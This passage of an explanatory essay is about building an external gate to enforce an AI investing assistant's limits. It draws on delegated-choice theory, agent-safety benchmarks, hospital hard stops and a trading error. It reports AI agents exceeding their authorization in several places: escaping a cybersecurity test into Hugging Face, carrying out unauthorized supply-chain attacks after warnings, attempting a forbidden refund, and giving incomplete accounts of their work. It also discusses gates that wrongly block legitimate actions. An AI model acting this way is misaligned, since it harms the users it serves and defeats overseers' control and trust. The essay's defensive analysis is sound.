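where the sum covers only the permitted codes *k*. Suppose the model would choose a forbidden fund 90% of the time, permitted fund A 6% of the time and permitted fund B 4% of the time. Once the program rules out the forbidden fund, A's probability rises to 60% and B's to 40%, although the model's view of them hasn't changed. Anyone who wants to use these probabilities as a measure of confidence should keep the original 6%.

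When an identifier has several codes, the same adjustment can favor a poor item. Say that without the restriction, the model begins with code 3 in 60% of cases, and only 1% of those lead to a permitted item. If the program adjusts the probabilities at every step, the model will still begin with 3 in 60% of cases, but will then have to finish with an item it would otherwise hardly ever have chosen. The YouTube system scores each sequence with the probabilities from before the restriction, so such an item keeps its low score.

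A model can also get stuck if the permitted options run out. The Uber Eats program therefore checks that at least one eligible restaurant remains before the model starts writing another. It also does not run if its data files come from catalogs with different numbers of entries. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that equal numbers don't prove that the catalogs match, and suggest comparing a fingerprint of the identifiers instead. The saver should make a similar check, since the assistant and the gate could be using different versions of the list.

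### How long the list should be

A longer list gives the assistant more chances to find a good fund, but each addition helps less than the last. In the earlier bell-curve model, the best-scoring of 20 well-documented funds returns 1.67 percentage points a year more than the average security. The figure is 2.07 for 60 funds and 2.24 for 100.

If the saver put the whole $20,000 into the best-scoring fund, lengthening the list from 20 funds to 60 would earn about $81 more a year, and going from 60 to 100 would add about $34 a year. Each step adds 40 funds to read about, which takes nearly seven hours. Going beyond 60 is therefore hard to justify for $20,000, though it could easily be worthwhile for someone investing $2 million.

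This calculation assumes that the assistant compares a long list as carefully as a short one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI shopping agents in a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built. In one version, 100 customers wanted Mexican food and the market had 300 restaurants. Each customer's agent searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with their agents and placed an order. An order with all the right dishes and amenities was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other order was worth nothing. The researchers measured the customers' total gain after paying.

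When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o (the smallest drop), 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but that didn't improve its results.

Part of the problem was that agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. *PriceBench* (2026), a later benchmark for booking agents, treats this as a habit a model must overcome before anyone can measure which qualifying options it prefers.

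The search matched words in the menus, so the extra results were probably worse matches than the first three. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a short list is better regardless of what is on it. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the decline came from the agents' limitations combined with the design of this market, and newer models may do better. When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching restaurants directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

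The saver can keep all 60 funds on the list without asking the assistant to compare them all at once. A program can put the funds in random order, get a score for each and choose only once all the scores are in, so that early funds have no advantage over later ones.

### When to leave out acceptable options

So far, the saver has excluded funds they wouldn't want. Economic theory suggests also excluding some they would accept. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) study a principal who sets the rules and lets someone else choose a project. The principal can verify what the chosen project is like but doesn't know which others were available. The model applies even if the chooser isn't selfish, as long as the chooser ranks the options differently from the principal, as an assistant with inaccurate scores does.

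The working version of the paper, by Armstrong and Vickers (2008), uses company mergers as an example. Suppose one merger would earn a company $10 million and cost consumers $2 million, a total gain of $8 million. Another would earn the company $6 million and save consumers $5 million, a total gain of $11 million. If a regulator permits every merger with a positive total gain, the company will propose the first. If the regulator forbids mergers that harm consumers, the company has to propose the second, which has the larger total gain.

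The stricter rule can backfire because the better merger may not be available. If that merger is available with probability *q*, the stricter rule produces an average gain of $11 million × *q*, compared with a certain $8 million under the looser rule. The stricter rule is therefore better only if *q* is above about 73%.

Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the chooser sometimes has more than one project available, the best rule forbids some projects that would benefit the principal. If a rule permits every project worth more than zero to the principal, slightly raising that minimum for the chooser's favorites excludes only projects worth almost nothing to the principal. The chooser will then sometimes switch to another permitted project, which is probably worth much more to the principal. Since the chooser's favorites displace the most alternatives, they should have to meet the highest minimum.

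A simple case shows how high. Suppose a project's value to the principal is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and its appeal to the chooser, *u*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The two are independent, the principal cares only about the former, and the number of available projects varies randomly around an average of *m* (a Poisson distribution). Armstrong and Vickers' condition for the best minimum value *r* then becomes

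r′(u) = m(1 − r)² / 4, with r(0) = 0

and its solution is

r(u) = m·u / (4 + m·u)

| Average number of projects | Minimum value for a project with no appeal | Minimum value for the most appealing project | Share of projects permitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 35% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.83 | 18% |

Half of all projects are worth more than zero to the principal, so both rules forbid many good ones. A chooser with more projects faces a stricter rule, because a good alternative is more likely to be available. Armstrong and Vickers prove this more generally, though only under certain conditions.

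The saver might apply this in the last step, when cutting the list from 84 funds to 60. Suppose they reject nine funds because they don't understand them. The other 15 each invest in a single theme, such as robotics, and the saver would be happy to buy one occasionally. But themed funds attract enthusiastic press coverage, so the assistant might rank one first nearly every week. If the saver removes them, they will miss an occasional decent purchase, but other funds will be able to rank first. The saver should do this only if themed funds crowded out better ones in past rankings.

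### The guarantee of half

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, study how much a principal loses by letting someone else choose. If the principal can verify the value of each proposal and accepts only those above a suitable threshold, the principal gets, on average, at least half the value of the best available option. This holds however badly the chooser's interests conflict with the principal's.

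If we ignore ties, we can set the threshold T so that the best available option is above it exactly half the time. In those cases, at least one option qualifies and the principal gets at least T, which contributes T/2 on average. The principal also gets whatever the chosen option is worth above T. For any given option, there is at least a 50% chance that no other option qualifies, in which case the chooser must pick the given option if it qualifies. So the principal gets, on average, at least half of each option's possible excess over T. The best option can't be worth more than T plus the sum of these excesses, so the principal gets at least half its value on average.

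No rule can promise more than half in every case. Suppose option A is always worth 1, while option B is worth 1/p with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Someone who could see both values would choose B when it is worth something and A the rest of the time, for an average of

p × (1/p) + (1 − p) × 1 = 2 − p

Suppose the chooser always prefers A. If the principal accepts both options, the chooser proposes A and the principal gets 1. If the principal accepts only values above 1, the chooser has to propose B whenever it is worth something, and the principal gets p × (1/p) = 1 on average. With p = 0.01, always choosing the better option would give the principal 1.99 on average, while either rule gives 1. As p gets smaller, the principal's share of this maximum approaches half.

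If the chooser's preferences are unrelated to the principal's, a suitable threshold raises the guarantee to at least 63% of the best option's value, provided exact ties essentially never occur. If the principal can also see how much the chooser likes each proposal, the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of options grows, because the principal can set a higher threshold for the chooser's favorites.

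To set the threshold, the principal has to know how many options the chooser examines and how their values vary. In their survey *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note that with a single chooser, a principal who doesn't know how values vary can't write a rule that guarantees any fixed share of the best option's value. In one model from the survey with competing choosers, the principal's share approaches 100% as the number of choosers grows, but each chooser gains only if the principal picks its proposal. Two copies of the same assistant with the same errors wouldn't compete in this way.

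### When the principal can't verify the value

The guarantee of half doesn't apply to the saver's list, because the gate can verify that a fund is on the list, but nobody can verify what the fund will be worth. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies this harder case. The principal knows how strongly the chooser favors each option (the option's "bias") but can only allow or forbid options by name.

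They give an example in which no list works well. Suppose each of 60 funds has a one-in-60 chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, and the assistant always picks the permitted fund that comes last in the alphabet. Someone who could see the values would get 0.64 on average, because there is a 64% chance that at least one fund is worth 1. With any list, the saver gets an average of 1/60, or about 0.017.

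Khodabakhsh and colleagues compare a simple rule, which allows every option whose bias is below a cutoff, with the best possible list rather than with perfect choice. When a firm's specialist chooses equipment that the firm pays for, the price measures the bias and the cutoff is a budget. If the options' values are independent, the best cutoff achieves at least a third of what the best list achieves. This is useful because finding the best list can be impractically slow when there are many options.

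The guarantee of a third also assumes that any option the principal can't forbid has a fixed value. A shop can decide what to offer, for example, but it can't stop a customer from buying elsewhere. If the value of that outside option varies at random, no fixed share is guaranteed. The best list may then be better than the best cutoff by a factor on the order of

log ρ / log log ρ

where ρ is the highest value that any option can have, divided by the average value that the best list achieves. This grows very slowly, so a cutoff does really badly only when the best list depends on enormous values that almost never occur.

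The saver's assistant can only choose from the list or send no alert. If it sends no alert, the money stays in the bank, where its value is roughly fixed, so this assumption is reasonable. But fund prices tend to rise and fall together, so the funds' values aren't independent, and Khodabakhsh and colleagues show that the guarantee of a third fails in that case too. Their theory supports leaving out the options that the assistant overrates most, but the saver can't use it to predict how much the list will achieve.

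### What approved lists cost trustees

Many American states once restricted trustees, who invest money for other people, to a *legal list* of approved investments, typically government bonds and mortgages, with few or no company shares. Massachusetts took another approach in 1830, when its highest court ruled in *Harvard College v. Amory* that trustees should invest as prudent people manage their own affairs. Most other states eventually adopted this prudent-man rule, but courts still tended to judge each investment separately and to regard shares as speculative. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that nearly every state has since adopted in some form, requires courts to judge the portfolio as a whole and bans no type of investment outright.

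The law changed because a risky investment can make a portfolio safer. Suppose two funds have uncorrelated yearly returns, each with a standard deviation of 20%. A rule that permits only funds with a standard deviation of 15% or less would reject both. But if a trustee put half the money in each, the portfolio's standard deviation would be about 14%, because one fund's losses would often coincide with the other's gains.

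In *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?*, the legal scholars Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2007) compared trust institutions' holdings across states from 1986 to 1997 to measure how trustees responded to the newer law. After a state adopted the prudent-investor rule, the institutions held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of their assets in shares and less in investments traditionally considered safe. The change in law explained 10% to 30% of the growth in their shareholdings during the period.

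If shares return five percentage points a year more than the investments they replaced, the shift would add roughly 0.08 to 0.23 points to a trust's yearly return, but also increase its risk. The older restrictions therefore had a modest cost, though a strict list probably costs more. Most states had already given up their legal lists by 1986, so the study mainly measures the move from one flexible standard to another.

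The saver's tests have the same weakness as the old law, because they apply to one fund at a time. All 60 funds could pass every test and still invest mostly in large American companies, in which case the assistant couldn't spread the saver's money more widely. Before approving the list, the saver should check what the funds hold as a group and make room for missing types, such as bond funds or funds that invest abroad.

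## Where the check runs and which facts it may trust

The gate that applies the saver's caps and list of 60 funds can be a short program:

```
check(proposal):
    order = parse(proposal)                # fund identifier and amount
    fund  = approved_list[order.fund_id]
    facts = fund_records[order.fund_id]    # fee and price, with dates

    lock counters
        committed = spent + reserved
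        pass only if
            fund is on the list and its approval is current
            facts are present and recent
            facts.fee <= 0.5%
            0 < order.amount <= 4000
            committed + order.amount <= 20000
            alerts_in_last_7_days < 2
        if pass: reserve order.amount and count one alert
    unlock counters

    write order, facts, committed and verdict to the log
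    if pass: send alert(fund.name, order.amount)
    else:    return the reason to the assistant
```

Suppose the saver has spent $12,000 on three purchases and hasn't yet answered yesterday's alert for $4,000. The assistant now proposes buying $3,500 of a listed fund. The gate reads the identifier and amount from the proposal, finds the fund on the list and fetches its fee and price from a data provider. It then locks the counters so no other check can use them until this one finishes. The purchase would raise the saver's committed total from $16,000 to $19,500, and the alert would be the second in seven days. Both are within the limits, so the proposal passes. The gate reserves $3,500, logs the verdict and sends the alert. If the saver buys, the $3,500 moves from reserved to spent. If they decline or the alert expires, the gate releases the money.

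The amount has to be above zero because a negative amount would pass the $4,000 limit and lower the total. The gate reserves the money before it sends the alert. If it crashes between the two steps, $3,500 is unavailable until the reservation expires. If it sent the alert first, a crash could leave the saver with an alert that no counter includes.

### Every path has to go through the gate

These checks protect the saver only if the assistant has no other way to contact the saver or access their money. An assistant with its own email account could send a third alert in a week without going through any check. Only the gate should therefore have the credentials for sending alerts, and the assistant shouldn't have the brokerage password.

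Brooker, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) engineer who works on safety for cloud agents, describes the same arrangement for them in *Agent Safety is a Box*. Each agent runs in an isolated environment whose network settings block all traffic except to one gateway, which controls which tools the agent can use and how. He accepts that careful prompting raises an agent's success rate, but he wants the limits outside the agent because people use agents for their flexibility, and flexible behavior is hard to limit from within.

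The paragraph of reasons could also expose the saver to praise for a company that isn't on the list. The gate can't catch this because it checks only an identifier and an amount, so the pseudocode leaves the paragraph out. If a saver wants the reasons, the gate can print the checked fund and amount at the top and mark the rest as unchecked.

### When a correct rule reads a wrong fact

Suppose the saver adds a clause that permits only funds with a risk grade of 3 or lower, on a scale from 1 to 7. The assistant puts a grade in each proposal, and the gate compares that grade with the limit. If the assistant misreads a 5 as a 3, the fund passes even though the gate's comparison is correct. To prevent this, the gate should look up the grade in the fund's official documents instead of using the assistant's figure.

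The assistant can still supply the fund and the amount, because those are its choices rather than claims about the world. The gate sends an alert for exactly that fund and amount, so the alert matches what the assistant supplied. Yu and colleagues follow a similar principle in NOMOS, the policy compiler described earlier, whose gate takes facts from tool results and the user but never from the model's own statements.

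Users can be wrong or dishonest too. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on the simulated airline of τ²-bench. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with a gate that read the booking record handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without one did so in at most 1 of 16. A user's word is good evidence only about what the user decides, such as whether they agree to a change.

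*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from a simulated shop. A customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account. The agent's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal anyway. When the paper's system, Agent-C, checked the requested account against the payment method recorded for the order, the agent declined the PayPal refund.

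A lookup helps only if the agent can't edit the record. If the assistant maintains the saver's spreadsheet of risk grades, the gate still depends on the assistant's claim. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes a safeguard for agents that have to write to a database. For an agent that turns receipts into tax deductions, a rule can require every expense to come from an existing receipt, and the database then rejects any expense the agent invents. The checks added almost no running time in five database systems, but they cover one query at a time, so they can't enforce a rule about a series of queries.

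**Two proposals at once.** Counting unanswered alerts as spent isn't enough if two proposals for $4,000 arrive in the same second. With $16,000 already committed and no lock, both checks read $16,000 and pass, because neither alert exists yet when the other check reads the total. The saver could then spend $24,000. If *n* checks run at once, the total can exceed the cap by up to

(n − 1) × $4,000

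With the lock, the second check waits until the first has reserved its money, then reads $20,000 and rejects the proposal. Each proposal also needs its own number so that the gate doesn't reserve the money twice if the assistant resends a proposal after a network failure. If the gate can't read the counters, it should reject the proposal, because treating an unreadable total as zero would make the whole $20,000 available again.

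An old price can let an order over the limit pass the check when a proposal gives a number of shares instead of a dollar amount. At yesterday's price of $38, 100 shares of a fund cost $3,800. At today's $42 they cost $4,200, which is over the limit. The gate should store the time of each price and reject old ones. A price from this morning is fine for a fund that sets one price a day, but not for one whose price changes by the second.

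Even a fresh price can be out of date by the time the saver buys, because the alert may come in the evening and the purchase the next day. A limit order buys only at or below a stated price, so with a limit of $40 a share, 100 shares can't cost more than $4,000 before fees. Making every proposal in dollars, as the saver's assistant does, is even simpler.

### When a fact is missing

For the saver, a missing grade, total or price should mean a refusal, since a missed purchase is cheaper than a bad one.

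Reddy and colleagues chose the opposite default for crashes in a gate's code. Their system records the error and lets the agent's action through, so that bugs in the gates don't block legitimate work. That's reasonable in a simulated airline, but on a real account it would remove the protection whenever the gate crashed.

Refusing by default blocks more recommendations as the number of required facts grows. If the clauses depend on four data sources, and each is unavailable 1% of the time independently of the others, the gate can't complete about 4% of its checks. The saver can't tell an outage from a week in which the recommender had no good ideas. The log should therefore distinguish "broke a rule" from "could not check", and the gate should alert the saver if it has been unable to check anything for a day.

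The default for missing data can differ from clause to clause. A film recommender for children should exclude a film with no listed age rating, but it can allow one with no listed running time.

### Four places to put the check

A rule can sit in the model's prompt, in the application that carries out the action, in a gateway between the model and the application, or in the operating system.

| Place | What the check can read | What it misses |
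| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The conversation and the meaning of its words | Records outside the conversation, and the model may not comply |
| Application code | The exact order and the application's own data | Actions in other applications |
| Gateway | Every call that passes through it and any facts supplied with the call | What a tool does after the call |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | The meaning of an action, such as whether a purchase fits the budget |

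Application code is often the simplest choice. The function that sends alerts can run the saver's checks first, so nobody needs a separate gateway. The simulated shop in τ²-bench enforces some of its rules this way. Its tool for canceling an order returns an error if the order is no longer pending. When Reddy and colleagues put gates in front of the shop's tools anyway, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be chance, and a bug in one gate explains most of it. The drawback of using application code is that each application needs its own copy of the rules, so a saver who later connects a second brokerage has to remember to add them there too.

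A gateway keeps the rules in one place. Brooker's example uses Cedar, a language for writing permissions, to let an agent issue refunds below $500. A Cedar rule for the saver might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"send_alert",
  resource in List::"approved_funds"
)
when { context.amount > 0 && context.amount <= 4000 };
```

The first three lines inside the parentheses specify who may act, what they may do and which funds they may do it with. The last line adds the condition. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, including cases the saver forgot. But it evaluates one request at a time and keeps no totals, so to enforce the $20,000 cap, the gateway has to supply the current total with each request and do the locking itself.

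Gateways also can't follow what happens inside a tool. A coding agent may make one call to run a program, which may then change hundreds of files without another call. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to open a file, start another program or use the network. One of its rules stops a programmer's agent, and every program the agent starts, from committing code (saving it to the project's history) unless the tests have passed. ActPlane also returns the reason for a refusal, whereas ordinary operating-system restrictions return only an error code, which the agent can't learn how to comply from.

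To find out which rules the kernel could enforce, Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. They found 1,361 rules:

- 17% concern only reasoning, communication or style, such as explaining a change before making it.
- 38% require a look at what a file contains.
- 29% concern a single event, such as running a forbidden command.
- 16% concern the order of events or the flow of data between them.

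ActPlane covers the last two groups, which make up 45% of the rules. Few rules were ready to enforce as written. For example, "run the tests" leaves out the command. ActPlane therefore lets the agent fill in such details and write its own rules, but the agent can't weaken rules loaded before it started.

On a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built from these files, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives they tried, including filtering prompts and matching patterns in tool calls. It slowed the agents by 1.9%. On 361 personal-assistant tasks from another benchmark, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behavior that occurred without it.

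The saver could use this kind of check to make sure the assistant's programs connect only to the gate. This check couldn't replace the gate, because a rule about network connections can't distinguish a $4,000 order from a $40,000 one.

### What gates changed in tests

Reddy and colleagues wrote four deterministic gates by hand for the airline in τ²-bench. Each gate compares the agent's proposed change with the current database and returns a reason if it blocks the change. The agent, GPT-4o mini, is a small and now old model, and it attempted each of 50 tasks five times.

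The gates raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose more steeply, from 8.0% to 26.0%.

Refusing actions helps an agent finish its work because a refusal gives it a reason to try again. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed change, including a forbidden one, and report no error. Without gates, 78% of failures ended with a wrong database and no error message. Even with gates, the agent doesn't always recover. In one task, the same gate kept blocking it and it failed all five times.

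The gates varied in quality. Reddy and colleagues audited them by counting a refusal as correct if the task's reference solution also left out the change.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The booking must be eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage changes must match the allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
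| The number of passengers can't change | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The paper attributes nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate. The evidence for this is thin, because removing that gate from a larger set of five lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it. The evidence is therefore stronger for the benefit of the whole set than for the contribution of any one gate.

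Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, and they didn't try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt. Some of the gain may also come from the explanation given with each refusal.

Agent-C enforces rules about the sequence of actions. For example, a shop's agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. Formally, this rule requires that an earlier lookup of the customer succeeded and that the order exists and belongs to that customer. Agent-C records every call and its result. When the model proposes another call, a solver (a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once) checks whether adding it would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C has the model generate a different call.

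Kamath and colleagues tested this on simulated shop and airline tasks:

| Model | Compliance, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within policy, without → with Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

The design guarantees 100% compliance with the formal rules, so that figure doesn't show whether the rules capture everything in the written policy. The right-hand column is more informative because it also measures task completion. The differences were larger on the shop tasks with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, which completed 25.5% of tasks within policy on its own, 9.6% when a second model guarded it and 53.3% with Agent-C.

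The saver could also set a rule about the order of actions, such as "no alert about a fund until the gate has fetched that day's price". The gate's log already contains the facts needed to check it.

### Whether better models make the gate unnecessary

The gate may become a nuisance if models learn to stay within their instructions. *VReAct* (2026), which describes an agent design with built-in checks, provides some evidence for this. Its main experiment used a model with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) because a 70-billion-parameter model already avoided many of the failures the checks are meant to catch.

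The best evidence comes from a test that OpenAI built after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

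The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ranked the same two models in the opposite order, so a perfect score on one test of staying within scope evidently doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorized software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra continued after an explicit warning that anything not listed was out of scope. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently if it recognized a simulation.

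Newer models aren't always better at this either. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also gave less reliable accounts of its own work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles, so the model's persistence and its trouble staying within scope may be related.

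OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This is a good reason to have the gate write the log instead of relying on the assistant's account.

A better model would not prevent some of the failures described above. Two flawless assistants that each read a total of $16,000 would still overspend together, and a flawless assistant with yesterday's price would still get the cost wrong. The provider may also replace the model without asking the saver, which would make the saver's experience with the old model less useful, but the gate's rules would stay the same.

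The gate's value also depends on the number of proposals. Suppose a model breaks a cap once in 10,000 proposals. At two alerts a week, the saver has about a 1% chance of a breach in a year. A company that handles 10 million proposals a day would have about 1,000 breaches a day. Even for the saver, a 1% yearly chance that the model proposes spending the entire $200,000 justifies a few lines of code.

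The objection is stronger against a gate that makes mistakes. As models improve, they attempt fewer forbidden actions, but the gate may keep refusing legitimate ones. Reddy and colleagues found signs of this with GPT-5.2. The same four gates raised its overall success rate from 61.2% to 71.6% but made it do worse on three tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has repeated the test.

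In the audit of the four gates, the baggage gate wrongly refused 20 changes for each one it correctly refused, so it is worth keeping only if a forbidden baggage change does more than 20 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The gate that requires reading a record first made two wrong refusals for every seven correct ones. If a better model attempted a tenth as many forbidden changes but the number of wrong refusals stayed the same, the ratio would be 20 wrong refusals for every seven correct ones. None of the cancellation gate's 161 refusals were wrong, so there would be little reason to remove it even if a better model rarely triggered it.

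## When a limit blocks a good choice: overrides and exceptions

Any fixed limit will sometimes cause a false block, which means it blocks a proposal that the rule's author would have wanted to allow. Suppose the assistant proposes putting $4,000 into a fund of inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The saver wants some protection against inflation, and none of the 60 approved funds offers it. The gate still blocks the purchase because the fund isn't on the list.

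After blocking a choice, the gate could do nothing more, offer the next eligible option, refer the choice to a person, or queue a rule change for someone to consider later.

| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | A mistake would be large or irreversible, and waiting is cheap | Some good choices are lost |
| Offer the next eligible option | Options are close substitutes, and someone needs one now | The substitute may be much worse |
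| Ask a person | Both a wrong refusal and a wrong approval would be expensive, and there is time to look | The person's time, and approvals given out of habit |
| Queue a rule change | The same block keeps coming back, and nothing has to happen today | No help with the present case |

A film recommender should nearly always offer the next-ranked film, since the worst result is a dull evening. The saver can accept a substitute too, as long as the assistant is allowed to send no alert when the next fund scores poorly. If an action is easy to reverse and delay would be harmful, a program can let it through and have someone review it afterward. That would suit a restaurant booking but not a bank transfer to a stranger.

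Asking a person is worth the trouble only if

p × G > c

where *p* is the chance that the blocked proposal is a good one, G is what it would gain and *c* is the cost of the person's time, assuming the person judges correctly. Say a good blocked fund would return one percentage point a year more than the best approved fund, or $40 a year on $4,000. If one blocked proposal in ten is that good, asking gains $4 a year on average, which hardly pays for 20 minutes of reading. So the saver's gate should refuse by default, and the saver should look further only when they have a reason of their own, such as the missing protection against inflation. In a hospital, G can be a patient's life, and asking is worthwhile even when *p* is small.

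### Hard and soft stops in hospitals

A user can't override a hard stop but can click past a soft one. Hospitals have compared the two for years, because their ordering software warns doctors about dangerous drug doses and combinations.

In 2010, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues published a trial of software that blocked doctors from ordering warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take both. Doctors could override the block only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop". The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either this block or the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened.

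The trial counted an alert as successful if the doctor didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the nearly hard stop (57.2%) and 20 of 148 without it (13.5%). But two patients got the antibiotic late and two got warfarin late when they needed it, and the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. None of the four patients came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. After the trial ended, the hospitals abandoned the alert, according to PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

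At the control group's success rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded, so the nearly hard stop prevented roughly 85 more orders, or 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether that benefit outweighs the delays depends on how many of the 85 orders would have led to serious bleeding, which can't be determined from these counts. The ten-minute measure is also lenient, since an alert counted as a success even if the doctor reordered the drug after 11 minutes.

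Later research mostly confirms that hard stops change what people do. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies, counting a block as a hard stop even if a third party could lift it. Four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones. Hard stops did better in three, and the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None of the four compared how many patients came to harm, so the evidence on behavior is much better than the evidence on safety.

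People also try to get around hard stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* gives examples from the review. In one hospital, clinicians stopped using a template for notes because it contained hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold. An AI assistant could also supply false figures if its gate explained each refusal and then accepted whatever the assistant entered next, which is another reason for the gate to look up facts itself.

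For soft stops, the results depend heavily on how insistent the warning is. A hospital study from August 2026, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, reports three levels of alert:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The hospital didn't assign the levels at random, so part of the difference may come from the type of error. For example, wrong doses mostly triggered warnings, while drugs prescribed for an unsuitable condition triggered reminders. Still, reminders that stop one prescription in a hundred are close to useless, and 52,146 of them distract doctors from the warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that doctors can override more than 90%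 of medication alerts, and that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so doctors miss valid alerts too.

Clinicians override alerts less often when the alerts are better targeted. A genetic test can show that a patient breaks down anti-inflammatory painkillers slowly. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode 37% of alerts (882 of 2,361) that appeared only for such patients.

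### Doctors and savers

None of these studies tested people who approve an AI's proposals. The closest match is probably an employee who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day, because that employee, like a doctor, sees many mostly harmless warnings and has other work to do. The saver sees at most two alerts a week, so a 90% override rate doesn't predict how often they would override one.

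A doctor who overrides a warning is also defending their own order. The saver has less reason to insist on a purchase the assistant suggested, though a persuasive paragraph can change that. The saver can also nearly always wait a week, while a patient may need a drug within the hour. The treatment delays that ended Strom's trial are therefore a weaker objection to hard stops on purchases than on prescriptions.

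### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A case from finance shows in more detail what happens when one screen mixes hard and soft stops. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), each reconstructed what followed in a *Final Notice* (2024).

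The trader meant to enter a basket value of $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead. The order was therefore for 58 million units of a share index at about $7,684 each, or $444 billion. When the trader checked the basket's value in another field, it showed the expected figure with a minus sign, −58,000,000, because the price feed for that field was down and the software had replaced the price with −1.

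A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" and then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that correctly showed the remaining value as about $196 billion.

| Stage | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Basket as entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on the order screen | $248 billion |
| Passed on after the override | $196 billion |
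| Rejected or suspended by later controls | $170 billion |
| Sold before the trader canceled the rest | $1.4 billion |

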